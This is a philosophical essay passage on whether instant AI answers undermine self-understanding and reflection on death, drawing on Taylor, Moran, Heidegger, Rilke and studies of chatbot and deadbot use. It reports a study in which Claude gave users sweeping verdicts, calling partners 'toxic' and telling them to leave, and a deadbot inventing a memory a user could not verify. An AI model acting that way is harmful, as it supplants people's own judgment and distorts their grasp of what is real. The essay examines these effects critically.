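Koralus's test for a fast answer is whether the person would still accept it after thinking about the questions they skipped. The test is hardest to apply when the answer is about the person. Someone can check a train time against a timetable, but they have no similar record to check when the question is whether they are staying in a marriage out of love or habit. Whether a quick answer to such a question is harmful depends on what self-understanding is and whether people can get it by being told.

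### What "self-understanding" can mean

Self-understanding sometimes means knowing facts about oneself. A woman may learn from her watch that she sleeps badly on Sundays, and from a colleague that she interrupts people when she is tired. Other people can discover such facts as well as she can, and often sooner.

Self-understanding can also mean a person's understanding of what they care about, why they acted as they did, and what they should do next. A woman whose watch tracks her sleep may know a great deal about it and still not see that she dreads Mondays because she no longer believes in her work.

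Finally, people have views of humanity as a whole, and have thought of human beings as made in God's image, as the rational animal, and as descendants of earlier apes. Someone can hold one of these views without having thought much about their own life, or understand their own life very well without any opinion about human nature.

Writers who worry about AI and self-understanding often move between these meanings without saying so. Kissinger's question about consciousness concerned whole civilizations, and Kizilhan wrote about a generation. But the claim that fast answers displace questions is about individuals, and the best experiments on it used fractions and school algebra. Humanity's picture of itself can also change while people go on asking as much as ever. Copernicus and Darwin both changed it greatly without making people less curious.

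The case that asking is part of self-understanding is strongest for a person's understanding of their own life.

### Taylor on guilt and other feelings

In *Self-interpreting animals*, an essay collected in a 1985 book, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor holds that human beings are animals that interpret themselves. Guilt can change when a person sees their actions differently, whereas a kidney stone stays the same size whatever its owner thinks of it. Suppose a man feels guilty for having moved abroad when his mother was getting old, but later comes to believe that she wanted him to go and that he did nothing wrong. His guilt will normally fade, perhaps into sadness, because it depended on the belief that he had let her down.

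In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Taylor argues that becoming clear about oneself involves getting the facts right but also "changes the object known". Likewise, a mistake about oneself can be a form of self-delusion or bad faith as well as a false belief.

This idea is easy to exaggerate. To get rid of his guilt by giving it another name, the man has to believe the new description, and he can't do that at will. He needs a reason, such as remembering what his mother said at the airport. Even then the guilt may persist, just as some people who know the accident statistics are still afraid of flying.

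Taylor's point is about accepting an interpretation, wherever it comes from. The man's sister could have told him that their mother wanted him to go. A chatbot could have suggested it in five seconds if he had described the conversation at the airport, and his guilt might have faded just the same.

### Moran on making up one's mind

The philosopher Richard Moran points out that people can say "I don't know what I want" in two different situations. They may have a desire they can't identify, like someone who gets jealous whenever a friend mentions a new boyfriend and can't think why. Evidence about their behavior can help them identify that desire. Or they may not have decided what is worth wanting. Then they have to make up their mind, because there is no hidden desire to find.

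Beliefs work in a similar way. In an example Moran takes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war. To answer, you think about armies and alliances, not about yourself. An AI that had read all your messages might predict your answer correctly. But if you adopted the prediction, you would have an opinion about war without considering anything that makes war likely.

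Moran also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to quit but whose record suggests that he will relapse. He may tell himself that since he is bound to gamble sometime, he might as well do it tonight, in a controlled way. Each relapse then makes the prediction more accurate and his resolution weaker. But he would also be fooling himself if he ignored his record. The sensible course is to leave his bank card at home because of it, and still resolve not to gamble. An app that put his risk of relapse at 70% could give him a reason to leave the card behind, but he would still have to make the resolution himself.

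In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran responds to critics who ask what is wrong with looking at oneself as a spectator would, and whether doing so is really a way of evading responsibility. The gambler's case suggests that looking at oneself this way does no harm as long as one also does something else.

Corbi (2007) objects that Moran's sharp distinction between deliberating and theorizing about oneself still owes too much to Descartes's picture of self-knowledge, which Moran wanted to escape. In Corbi's view, much of what Moran describes as an exchange between two attitudes takes place within deliberation. If so, people can use what they learn about their own habits directly in deciding what to do, and an AI that tells them about those habits is helping them deliberate, though they still have to reach the decision themselves.

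Moran's account fits beliefs and intentions better than it fits some other things people want to know about themselves. People can't learn whether they snore by making up their minds about it. A widower who finds he has laid two places at the table discovers how much he misses his wife, but he didn't decide to miss her.

### Heidegger on a question people live with

In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger wrote that a human being is a being for whom its own being is an issue. Unlike a stone, a person has to live as someone in particular, such as a nurse or a soldier, and could have lived differently. Taylor describes the view that humans are self-interpreting animals as one of the basic ideas of Heidegger's philosophy.

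Heidegger's view seems to support the self-understanding premise, because it makes a question part of what people are. But this isn't a question in the sense that matters for Friedman's account of inquiry. A nurse who goes to work every morning is taking a stand on how to live, even if she has never wondered about it. A chatbot can't settle the question of who she is to be, because in Heidegger's sense that question stays open for as long as she lives.

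A chatbot could help her avoid facing it. Heidegger thought people avoid it most of the time anyway, by doing what "one" does and thinking what "one" thinks, until something such as the prospect of death disturbs them. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people is a convenient source of what one thinks, but so were newspapers and neighbors when Heidegger published *Being and Time* in 1927.

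In a later lecture, Heidegger argued that modern technology leads people to treat everything as stock waiting for use. Reyburn applies this argument to AI in *The question concerning AI* and is most alarmed that technology can hide people from themselves. Reyburn describes a woman who dealt with a trauma by using AI to design "safe spaces" for other sufferers. Reyburn suggests that such people sometimes need to face their fear, and that the assumption behind the project hid this possibility.

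The example shows how a useful answer can leave a bad question unchallenged. But the woman could have made the same assumption with a human architect, and Reyburn admits that viewing technology as Heidegger did encourages hyperbole.

### The argument in steps

Taylor, Moran and Heidegger differ in many ways, but their views suggest a common argument, which none of them states in this form:

1. A person's life depends partly on how they interpret it and what they commit themselves to.
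2. An interpretation or a commitment is a person's own only if they accept it because of reasons they can see.
3. Nobody else can do this accepting for them.
4. To accept it in this way, they have to treat the matter as a question, at least briefly.

Conclusion: people can't come to understand their own lives just by receiving answers, because asking is part of the understanding.

Premise 4 is the most doubtful. Many people have believed since childhood that cruelty is wrong and have never questioned it, yet the conviction is surely their own. Similarly, if a friend says that you only apologize when you want something, you may see immediately that it's true. Perhaps you did quickly ask yourself whether the friend was right. But if half a second of asking is enough, fast answers are not much of a threat to asking.

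A weaker and safer version of the premise is that self-understanding requires people to be able to question how they see their own lives, and to do so when they have reason for doubt. This version allows for childhood convictions and sudden recognition. People could also ask themselves few questions for years and still have the ability when they needed it, so the danger would be losing that ability or no longer noticing the reasons for doubt.

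The argument also doesn't require the question to come before the answer. You could hear your friend's remark first and then spend a month wondering whether it was fair. You could do the same if an AI told you something about yourself before you had asked.

### A complete account of yourself

Suppose an AI gives you a true and complete account of your character and motives before you have wondered about them. According to the account, you became a doctor to please your father, you are kind to strangers because they ask so little of you, and you have stayed in your hometown out of fear, which you call loyalty. You have good reason to trust the AI, and you believe all of it.

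People now know more facts about themselves than anyone before them. Some of these facts are valuable, because people can be afraid for decades without noticing.

Moran discusses a patient who still lacks something after her analyst has convinced her, on good evidence, that she feels betrayed by a parent who died. She can report this feeling as she might report a diagnosis, but when she thinks about the parent, she doesn't believe that she was betrayed. Her feeling and her judgment about the parent are no longer connected, and more evidence that she has the feeling won't help. She needs to ask whether the parent wronged her, and the answer has to affect what she feels.

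You may be in the same position with your fear. The AI's account explains why you have stayed in your hometown, but it doesn't settle whether you should leave. You may have stayed at first out of fear and have better reasons now, such as friends you love and patients who need you. You still have to decide whether those reasons are good enough, however well the AI has described your motives.

The account may also go out of date as you read it. If Taylor is right, learning that your loyalty is fear could soon change how you feel about the town. The AI could try to allow for this by predicting your reaction, but that won't work if you always do the opposite of what anyone tells you you'll do. It could then correctly predict whether you'll leave only if it kept the prediction from you. For someone this contrary, no account they are allowed to read can be both true and complete. Most people are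 less contrary, so the AI could often allow for their reactions.

A real system would have to work from records of the past. In *The AI Mirror*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI to a mirror. In *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, Lee (2025) explains that this mirror both reflects and distorts people's habits, and that Vallor considers many of these systems backward-facing. In a passage in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Vallor writes that such tools increasingly tell people not only who they are but "who we will become". A doctor who has always avoided conflict might accept a machine's description of her as conflict-averse, and so never try anything else. The same description could also finally prompt her to complain to her boss.

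Tobias Rees, a philosopher who founded a studio that works on AI and art, hopes for a machine much like the one in the thought experiment. In *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, a 2025 interview in Noema, he imagines a private AI that runs only on a person's own devices and has access to their emails, photos and voice memos. It would show them patterns in their thinking and behavior, discuss with them whether these patterns hold them back, and help them change. Rees connects this with the exercises Greek and Roman philosophers used to work on themselves.

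Even so, he says that AI "cannot be smart for me", because people still need insights of their own to live their lives. He and Moran therefore agree about what a machine can't supply. Rees's version is also better than the complete account in one respect, because its user can respond to it. A person who asks the AI whether a pattern is really so bad, and argues with the reply, is already doing what the patient failed to do.

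### Friends, therapists and novels

People have always learned about themselves from others. A friend may notice that you are in love before you do. A therapist may notice that you talk about your boss the way you talk about your mother, and a reader may recognize their own self-pity in a character. If people can't receive self-understanding from a machine, it seems they can't receive it from friends, therapists or books either, which would be absurd.

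This reply does not refute the argument from Taylor, Moran and Heidegger, which requires only that people do something with the help they receive. But that requirement is no reason to think an AI's help is worse than a friend's. Anyone who thinks it is worse has to identify a difference in how the help works.

Chatbots plausibly differ from novels, therapists and friends. Readers of a novel have to see its resemblance to their own lives for themselves. Many therapists are slow to offer a verdict, and the psychologist Carl Rogers wanted his clients to recover their own sense of what they valued. Friends get tired of a subject and disagree with one another. A chatbot will give a verdict on someone's husband at any hour, and another if that person asks again. It could also be as restrained as a good therapist, so the difference depends a lot on how its makers design it and how people use it.

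### What people ask Claude about their own lives

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases in which people let an AI take over their judgment. It covered 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models classify and summarize the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

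Sharma and colleagues' central notion is situational disempowerment. People are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. The example given is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy ahead of wildlife they care about more, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view. Neither deferring to someone else nor losing a skill counts as disempowerment in itself, so a person who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars is no worse off by this standard.

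A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly counted conversations that had the potential to disempower someone. Severe cases were rare. In its summary, Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs (roughly 1,150 in the sample), 1 in 2,100 for value judgments (roughly 710) and 1 in 6,000 for actions (roughly 250). Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

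About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which keeps the overall rates low.

The findings on value judgments are the closest to self-understanding. In a moderate case, someone might regularly ask the AI whether they are a good person. In a severe case, they might say they trust only the AI's ethical guidance. In one group of severe cases, users asked "am I wrong" or "does he love me" over 15 to more than 200 exchanges. Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave, and they accepted this without reasoning about it themselves.

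These people still asked many questions about some of the most important matters in their lives, but they asked as if someone else could look up the answers. In Moran's terms, they treated a decision as a discovery. If AI damages self-understanding in this way, we can't detect the damage by counting questions, because people may ask more of them as their self-understanding gets worse.

Anthropic stresses that users sought out these verdicts and rarely pushed back. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential, but were less favorable when they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them later said "it wasn't me" or regretted ignoring their own intuition. One would expect this if people can carry out a decision without having made it their own.

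Such signs of actual harm appeared in only 0.018% of conversations for actions and 0.048% for beliefs. None appeared for value judgments in the main sample, but the method could hardly have detected any, because it relied on people noticing that something had gone wrong and telling Claude in the same conversation. Someone who has gradually adopted an AI's values is unlikely to complain about it.

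Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate. This may mean only that different people were giving ratings, or that users had become more willing to discuss personal problems.

The ratings are rough. The AI's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, being off by one level can mean mistaking a moderate case for a severe one. All the conversations were with one company's models, and the researchers couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next. They also had no comparison group of people who took the same problems to friends, who also call people's ex-partners toxic, perhaps more often than Claude does.

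Sharma and colleagues treat values as "something that each person must discover for themselves", an idea they take from psychotherapy and other traditions and build into their definition of harm. Their results can't be evidence for the self-understanding premise, because that definition already includes an assumption very close to it. But if the premise is true, the results suggest that a small share of users are already letting AI do what they need to do themselves.

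### Arendt on machines that think and speak for us

Hannah Arendt was concerned with humanity as a whole. Her prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958) opens with the launch of the first artificial satellite the year before. It observes that scientists could express their discoveries in formulas and prove them by building things that worked, but could no longer put them into ordinary speech. Arendt warned that people might become permanently unable to "think and speak about the things which nevertheless we are able to do". They would then need machines to think and speak for them, and would be at the mercy of any device they could build.

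Parts of this now seem to describe current events. Machines speak, as she imagined, and two weeks after OpenAI published its computer-checked proof that a fluid can blow up under an outside force, NPR reported that mathematicians had learned very little from it.

But Arendt feared that people would be unable to understand what they were doing, which is different from losing the wish to ask. Speed matters to her argument only indirectly, because fast discoveries leave people less time to catch up. AI could also reduce the problem, since a chatbot can explain a formula in everyday language as many times as someone needs. People would then understand more of what they can do, as long as they could follow the explanation and didn't just trust it.

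### Whether AI shrinks or opens humanity's picture of itself

Vallor thinks people are already accepting a narrower view of what it means to be human. At a conference in September 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio why he kept calling AI "superhuman", by which he meant that it would outperform people at a "vast array of tasks". Vallor replies that the word means human to a greater degree. Nobody calls an airplane or a cheetah superhuman for being fast, and Superman deserves the name because he also loves, grieves and doubts. If a machine can be superhuman merely by performing tasks well, she argues, then being human must amount to performing tasks. She sees the same idea in factories that treated workers as inefficient machines and in schools that train children to produce the expected answers to test questions.

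Someone who calls a chess program superhuman usually means that it plays chess better than any human. Vallor's objection to the word is stronger against people who speak of superhuman AI in general, but even then she gives no evidence that those who hear the phrase come to value themselves less.

Some of her remarks about what AI can't do are also out of date. Downes, who writes about education and technology, called relying on the limits of today's AI "a bit of a straw man" and asked what the brain does other than compute.

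This counts against some of Vallor's claims about machines, but not against her main point, that it is a mistake to measure people by their output. That would be true even if a machine could do everything a brain does. Parents don't love their daughter less because a calculator is better at arithmetic. Vallor's point becomes more pressing as AI improves, because anyone who equates human worth with performance will have to conclude that people are worth less every year.

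Others have noticed a similar narrowing within AI research. According to *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration*, researchers who built game-playing systems reduced "play" to making legal moves to win, which was also Kissinger's complaint about Go. The article also suggests that the history of AI, usually told as steady progress, might be more accurately told as the story of a shrinking definition of intelligence. Vallor has since gone further, challenging the concept of general intelligence in a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute.

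Yet Vallor also hopes that AI will have the opposite effect. She cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who wrote in 1984 that people often rediscover the value of something when a technology has almost replaced it. Home cooking gained prestige after the microwave, and people kept running outdoors after treadmills appeared. She thinks machines that only perform tasks might similarly remind people of everything else they care about.

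Rees welcomes the change that Vallor fears. He argues that since the 1630s, modern people have understood themselves as having the intelligence and inner life that machines lacked. He believes that almost the whole vocabulary for what is special about people, including "creativity" and "freedom", rests on this contrast. AI is an intelligent machine, so it destroys the contrast and "leaves us in the open". He had made a similar case in *Non-Human Words* (2022) about GPT-3, a much weaker model.

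Rees sees this as an invitation to think again, and he cites an older example. The classicist Bruno Snell showed that Homer had no general word for the mind. Greek poets and philosophers developed a language for inner life only gradually, and later scholars credited much of this to the spread of writing. On this account, writing, which Plato's King Thamus blamed for weakening memory, also helped people reflect on themselves.

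Rees probably exaggerates how much depends on the contrast with machines. Aristotle called humans rational long before the 1630s, and he was comparing them with animals. Many religious people have never thought that they mattered because of their intelligence. The change that came with writing also took centuries, and although Rees said yes, "if we are lucky", when his interviewer asked whether AI would have a comparable effect, he doesn't show that it will.

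If he is right, though, AI gives people more to ask about themselves, as Koralus also thought. Nearly everyone can take their picture of humanity from others, as long as some people keep examining it. Most people who believe that humans descended from earlier apes, for example, never investigated the matter. They learned it at school, perhaps before they had thought to ask, and it is still part of how they see humanity. But people can't rely on others to examine a personal question for them, such as whether to leave their husband.

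## Questions about death and the meaning of life

People who worry about fast answers treat questions about death and the purpose of life as special because these questions don't seem to end with a decision. By contrast, someone who wonders whether to leave their husband can end the question by leaving or deciding to stay.

### One diagnosis and three kinds of question

Suppose a doctor tells Ruth that she has incurable cancer. She asks how long people with this cancer usually live, and the doctor says that half of them live more than fourteen months. Information answers this question as far as it can be answered. If a chatbot had given Ruth the same figure, she would have had the same answer, but without the doctor's company.

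Ruth then has to choose whether to have chemotherapy, which might give her three more months but would make her ill for most of them. She could learn everything about the drug and still be undecided. A chatbot can recommend a choice, but only her own decision can settle the question.

Ruth also wonders what her life has amounted to. On Monday she thinks it is enough that she taught several hundred children to read. By Thursday it doesn't seem enough, though she has learned nothing new. A visit from a former pupil may change her view again. The question stays open after any answer, because she has to keep finding the answer convincing as her circumstances change.

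The same words can express all three kinds of question. When Ruth asks "How long have I got?", she may want the figure, she may want help deciding when to stop work, or she may be frightened and want someone to sit with her. The kind of question also depends on who is asking. A devout patient may have regarded the purpose of life as settled since childhood, and on Friedman's view she then has nothing left to inquire into.

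A skeptic could say that live questions are only decisions people have to keep making, like the gambler's resolution to quit. That seems right about some of them, but it doesn't make a chatbot's answer any more final, because a chatbot can't renew Ruth's resolution for her every morning.

### Heidegger on dying for oneself

Heidegger gave the best-known account of why nobody can hand their death over to someone else. It appears in *Dasein's Possibility of Being-a-Whole*, a chapter of *Being and Time* ("Dasein" is his word for the kind of being that people are). People can stand in for one another in most of what they do, he observes, but "no one can take the Other's dying away from him." A colleague can take Ruth's classes, and her sister can collect her prescriptions. Someone could even die to save her, but she would still have to die later.

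Nobody can die for Ruth, but nobody can sneeze for her either, so this can't be all that makes death special. Heidegger adds that death would end all her other possibilities, so how she faces it affects how she sees them. *Possibility Tout Court* stresses that he always describes death as a possibility, while other interpreters have taken him to mean a condition or an experience. A possibility is already present for a healthy twenty-year-old as much as for Ruth, whereas people can put an event out of their minds until it is due.

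The philosopher Paul Edwards took Heidegger to mean that everyone dies alone, and objected that this is false because a person can die without dying alone. *Heidegger's World and Dasein's Death* replies that Edwards misread him. Heidegger did call death "non-relational", but he meant that each person has to take on their own death as a possibility, which is true even when relatives are present.

Heidegger thought people mostly avoid doing this by talking about death as something that happens to "one". Nobody doubts that one dies, "sometime, but not right away", as he puts it in *Being and Time*. The remark is true, but it concerns nobody in particular. Ruth has probably said something like it at funerals. A chatbot repeats it at greater length if it tells her that death is a universal part of life and that many people find comfort in their achievements. A reply that mentioned her pupils might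 help her more, but she would still have to relate it to her own death.

*Heidegger og den andres død* ("Heidegger and the Death of the Other") argues that people can learn what death means only by living with others, whereas Heidegger thought they could face their own death only by undoing their relations to others. Ruth may well have learned what death means when her father died. If the article is right, we should worry less about how fast AI answers than about whether it replaces the people who might have talked to her, since a slow machine would be just as poor a substitute for them.

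### Rilke's advice to a young man

In July 1903 the poet Rainer Maria Rilke replied to Franz Kappus, a 19-year-old cadet and aspiring poet who had written to him about his doubts. In the letter, published in *Letters to a Young Poet*, Rilke asked Kappus to be patient with whatever was unsolved in his heart and to cherish the questions themselves, like closed rooms or books in a strange language. He told Kappus not to look for the answers yet, because he "could not live them". "Live the questions now," Rilke wrote, and perhaps one distant day Kappus would live his way into the answer without noticing.

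Rilke expected an answer to come, but he advised waiting because Kappus wasn't yet able to live by it. A man of 19, for example, can read and agree that love requires letting the other person be free, yet not know how to do it until he is 40. According to LitCharts' summary of the letter, Rilke also said that nobody could answer Kappus's deep questions for him. In his first letter, Rilke had already warned him against expecting answers from outside to questions that only his innermost feeling could answer.

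Kappus received this advice in a letter from Rilke, whom he hardly knew. A chatbot could give the same advice in five seconds, so an instant reply can encourage someone to keep a question open. The advice suits the young better than the dying, however. Ruth has perhaps fourteen months to live, and it would be unkind to tell her to wait for a distant day.

Cooperman applies Rilke to AI. She holds that deep questions are hesitant and "find their words as they go", and that people have to live them, wonder about them and explore them with someone wiser, which a list of bullet points can't do for them. Still, the questions she asks AI daily include one about her husband: if Buddhists are right that the self is an illusion, "what am I loving when I love him?" Her essay places it between questions about his fatigue and a grow light for the geraniums.

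She found that AI responds to such questions by summarizing what philosophers and theologians have said, which was briefly stimulating but didn't satisfy her. She already avoids speculative subjects with her most practical friends, and she fears that if she keeps favoring questions AI can answer, the others will one day stop occurring to her.

Cooperman supposes that AI answers deep questions badly and other questions well, so that the other questions take over. People usually have a different danger in mind, that AI answers deep questions so well that people stop asking them. The same answer can't both satisfy and disappoint the same person, but AI might satisfy one person and disappoint another.

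### Whether a fluent answer can displace the question

A chatbot can replace a live question with a satisfying answer only if someone asks it the question, finds the reply good enough, stops wondering because of that reply, and doesn't start wondering again later.

Many people bring such questions to chatbots. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT received about 70 million religious requests a week between September 2025 and September 2026. According to Christianity Daily's *Islam Accounts for 45% of ChatGPT's Religion-Related Requests, Christianity 34%* (2026), about 22 million of these concerned the study of religious texts and 16 million customs and holidays. A similar number, roughly 26 a second, concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance.

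Requests about belief and meaning would still make up fewer than one in a thousand ChatGPT messages, based on the mid-2025 rate of 2.6 billion messages a day, or about 18 billion a week. The true number of questions about meaning is probably higher, because the count may miss people who ask what the point of their life is without mentioning religion. Tejeda y Moreno (2026) also points out in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests* that OpenAI doesn't explain how it recognizes requests about minority faiths.

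Jason DeRose interviewed some of these users for NPR, including a conservative Christian in Texas, a Jewish man from California and a practitioner of witchcraft in Virginia. His *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026) calls them a "small but devoted group" compared with people who use AI to get work done.

Young people use AI for advice more than for company. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by Gallup and a laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital. It found that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The published percentages don't separate advice about shoes from advice about suicide, so they don't show how often young people ask AI about things that matter to them.

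It is harder to say whether the replies seem good enough. Cooperman's did not, but in a British poll from October 2026, more than half of the adults who had consulted AI about their private lives or relationships thought it had helped them more than friends or family had, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026). People who trust AI that much about relationships may also trust it about death, but nobody seems to have asked them about this.

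No study has measured whether people stop wondering about death after a chatbot has answered them. The closest evidence is an Elon University survey, reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), in which 39% of Americans who use chatbots said they were becoming too dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves. The finding covers answers in general, so people may have been thinking of everyday tasks such as writing emails. The Claude users who kept asking whether their partners loved them had the opposite problem, since they couldn't stop asking even though they got an answer every time.

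The last step is the weakest. Ruth might read a kind, balanced reply about the worth of a teacher's life and fall asleep, but she will have another scan in March, and any comfort she took from the reply may not last beyond it. Healthy people have fewer reminders of death, but they go to funerals, and their parents get old. Events like these don't test an answer to 5/6 − 1/3.

The argument can still be repaired. Ruth might go back to the chatbot after every scan and never spend longer on the question than it takes to read three paragraphs. The question would then keep returning without her getting any further with it. A defender of the displacement premise should worry about this possibility, but there is no evidence of how common it is. To find out, researchers would have to follow seriously ill people for months and learn what they thought about and with whom. *Dying, Death, and the Afterlife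 in Human-Computer Interaction* (Albers, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2023), a review of earlier research on technology and death, found that studies had concentrated more on the bereaved than on the dying and had left spiritual meaning-making largely unexplored.

### Answers that were ready long before AI

Religions have long given quick answers to these questions. The first question in the Westminster Shorter Catechism, which Presbyterian children have memorized since the seventeenth century, is what the chief end of man is, and the answer is to glorify God and enjoy him forever. Most of those children had never wondered about it, so they got the answer before they asked the question, just as they could from a machine. Presbyterians have still thought a good deal about death.

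Philosophers have also given quick answers to questions about death. Epicurus argued around 300 BC that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it hasn't come, and when it has come we no longer exist. People have been disputing this argument for 2,300 years, though it takes only ten seconds to read.

One reply is that people learn a catechism as part of a congregation. Children who learned it later heard it at baptisms and burials, and their neighbors expected them to live by it. A chatbot's user can read a paragraph about the purpose of life and close the window, and nobody will expect them to act on it. This is a real difference, and OpenAI's researchers come close to granting it when they write that AI can't and shouldn't substitute for shared traditions and connections among people. But the difference has little to do with speed, since it applies equally to a paragraph in a self-help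 book.

Many people also seem to ask the chatbot about a religion they already practice. Requests about Islam rose during Ramadan, and those about Christianity rose around Easter. Nearly half of the requests about Christianity concerned passages in the Bible. People who ask what a verse means before a service are still practicing their religion, although they might once have asked the minister.

### People with nobody to ask

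The comparison with a minister or a wise friend applies only to people who have one. A RAND Corporation survey found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of them did so without telling anyone (Washington Times, 2026). For a 14-year-old who can't sleep for fear of dying and won't tell her parents, the alternative to a chatbot may be lying there alone. She would be living with an open question, as Rilke recommended, but that probably wouldn't do her much good.

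About 93% of the young people in the Gallup study reported at least one strong friendship in person. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* describes a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries. More of them found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot (51%) than with psychologists (37%), but friends (68%) and parents (61%) ranked higher than either.

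In the Gallup study, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The study warns that its results don't show whether loneliness leads young people to AI or AI makes them lonelier, and a third factor could explain both.

A chatbot may also prompt reflection that would not have happened otherwise. *Exploring the Impact of Meaningful Film Fragments on Reflective Thoughts about Death* (Hendrickx, Harmsen and Das) notes that people tend to avoid thinking about death and suppress the thoughts they have. A chatbot that raises the subject may therefore displace little reflection. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Ruben Albers and Marc Hassenzahl in which people talked about death with a chatbot designed for the purpose. Afterwards they were less anxious about death and more willing to discuss the end of life with people they loved.

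Heidegger would have distrusted the drop in anxiety, since he thought everyday talk about death soothes people who would do better to face it. The participants' new willingness to talk is harder to dismiss, because a conversation with a machine made them more open to conversations with people. This is good evidence against the idea that AI must close off questions about death. It is weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, which were not designed to discuss death.

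*Challenging futures* (2025) found more mixed results when people talked to a chatbot that simulated symptoms of dementia. When the researchers presented the chatbot as the person's own future self, people felt a strong connection and reflected on aging. When it was presented as a stranger, people often became frustrated, especially if they were trying to get something done. Neither version changed attitudes toward dementia. A chatbot can apparently make people think about their own decline, but they may first have to see it as themselves.

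The writers who worry most about death could also take some comfort from Heidegger. If nobody can take over a person's dying, then AI can't either, and Ruth's death stays her own however many chatbots she consults. AI could help her avoid thinking about it, but so could television or work, and people who avoid the thought can return to it. So Heidegger's account supports a worry about wasted time, which is serious for someone with fourteen months to live, but it gives no reason to think the question itself could disappear.

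### Talking to simulations of the dead

Some people now use AI to talk to those they have lost. A "deadbot" is a chatbot that imitates a dead person using the messages, posts and voice recordings they left behind. Coda Story, describing Microsoft's 2021 patent on the idea, quoted a manager at the company who admitted that it was "disturbing". Henrickson, of the University of Leeds, places such programs in a long line of attempts to communicate with the dead. They are new in that they can reply, whereas a grandmother's letters give the same words every time, which Socrates considered a fault of all writing.

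Li and Lan interviewed 26 people in China, aged 17 to 40, who had talked with a deadbot for at least a month. Most had lost a parent or grandparent, though one talked with a deadbot of a celebrity. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose assistant, so people can talk with a deadbot without going to a specialist company.

Users played a large part in creating the simulations of the dead. One left out anything that might shame the family. Another corrected the program when it sounded wrong, writing, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A man whose simulated uncle kept forgetting things blamed the uncle's age.

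The most striking case for the argument about fast answers is a woman who felt guilty for once thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She called a simulation of her grandmother and felt that her grandmother was forgiving her. "I know it is not real," she said, but it made her feel much better.

The granddaughter could once have found out whether her grandmother forgave her, but only her grandmother knew, and she died. After that the granddaughter could only live with the question, as mourners always have, and the machine offered her something that felt like an answer. If AI displaces questions that people have to live with, it should do so in a case like this. But she didn't mistake the simulation for her grandmother. Its answer was a guess, as it would have been if a kind aunt had told her "she would have forgiven you." And a person may be better off without guilt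 over a passing thought at a sickbed.

It is more troubling when people lose track of what is real. A woman showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph, and the program replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She didn't remember this, and began to wonder whether she had forgotten it or the program had made it up. The program had answered before she asked anything, and she may never know which explanation is right.

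Users also tended to idealize the dead. One woman said she was gradually forgetting how stern and stubborn her father had been, because she didn't want him to be like that. Mourners have always done this, but they usually have relatives who remember the dead person differently. A program whose only information about the father came from his daughter can't correct her memory of him.

In the interviews, deadbots seemed to postpone the thought of death for some users and prompt it for others. One man sent his simulated grandfather new photographs of the village and felt as though his grandfather were still alive and their relationship were continuing. Other users were repeatedly reminded of the death. The program's mistakes about the past broke the illusion and made them step back. In one conversation, the program reminded its user of the death directly when it said it wanted to hug her, then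 added, "I can only hug you in emptiness, I'm sorry." She was overcome and apologized to her grandmother.

Most users reported relief, but Li and Lan recruited them on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning. The study also required a month of use, which would have excluded people who tried a deadbot once and hated it. Li and Lan warn that long reliance could distort memory or help people avoid facing their loss, and say nobody yet knows the long-term effects.

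The study is also about other people's deaths, and none of the 32 questions in Li and Lan's interview guide is about whether talking to simulations of the dead made participants think about their own. A granddaughter who calls a simulation every evening might begin to feel that nobody, including her, is ever quite gone. She might equally wonder what her own simulated messages would sound like and who would want to hear them.

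## Whether people need to make discoveries themselves

Even if fast answers don't make people ask fewer questions, people could still lose something if machines always found the answers first. A mathematician might stay curious about prime numbers all her life but never again be the first to learn anything about them.

### Lederman's dread

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes fits of dread he has had about once a week since ChatGPT appeared. He imagines that AI goes well, so that nobody starves and machines do all the work, and asks whether human life would still have lost something forever.

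He grew up believing that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. He compares discovery to polar exploration. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Robert Falcon Scott, who arrived a month later, was devastated to come second. Discoveries are scarce in the same way, because "a territory, once seen, can't be seen first again". If discovery is valuable in itself, machines that made every discovery would cause an irreparable loss.

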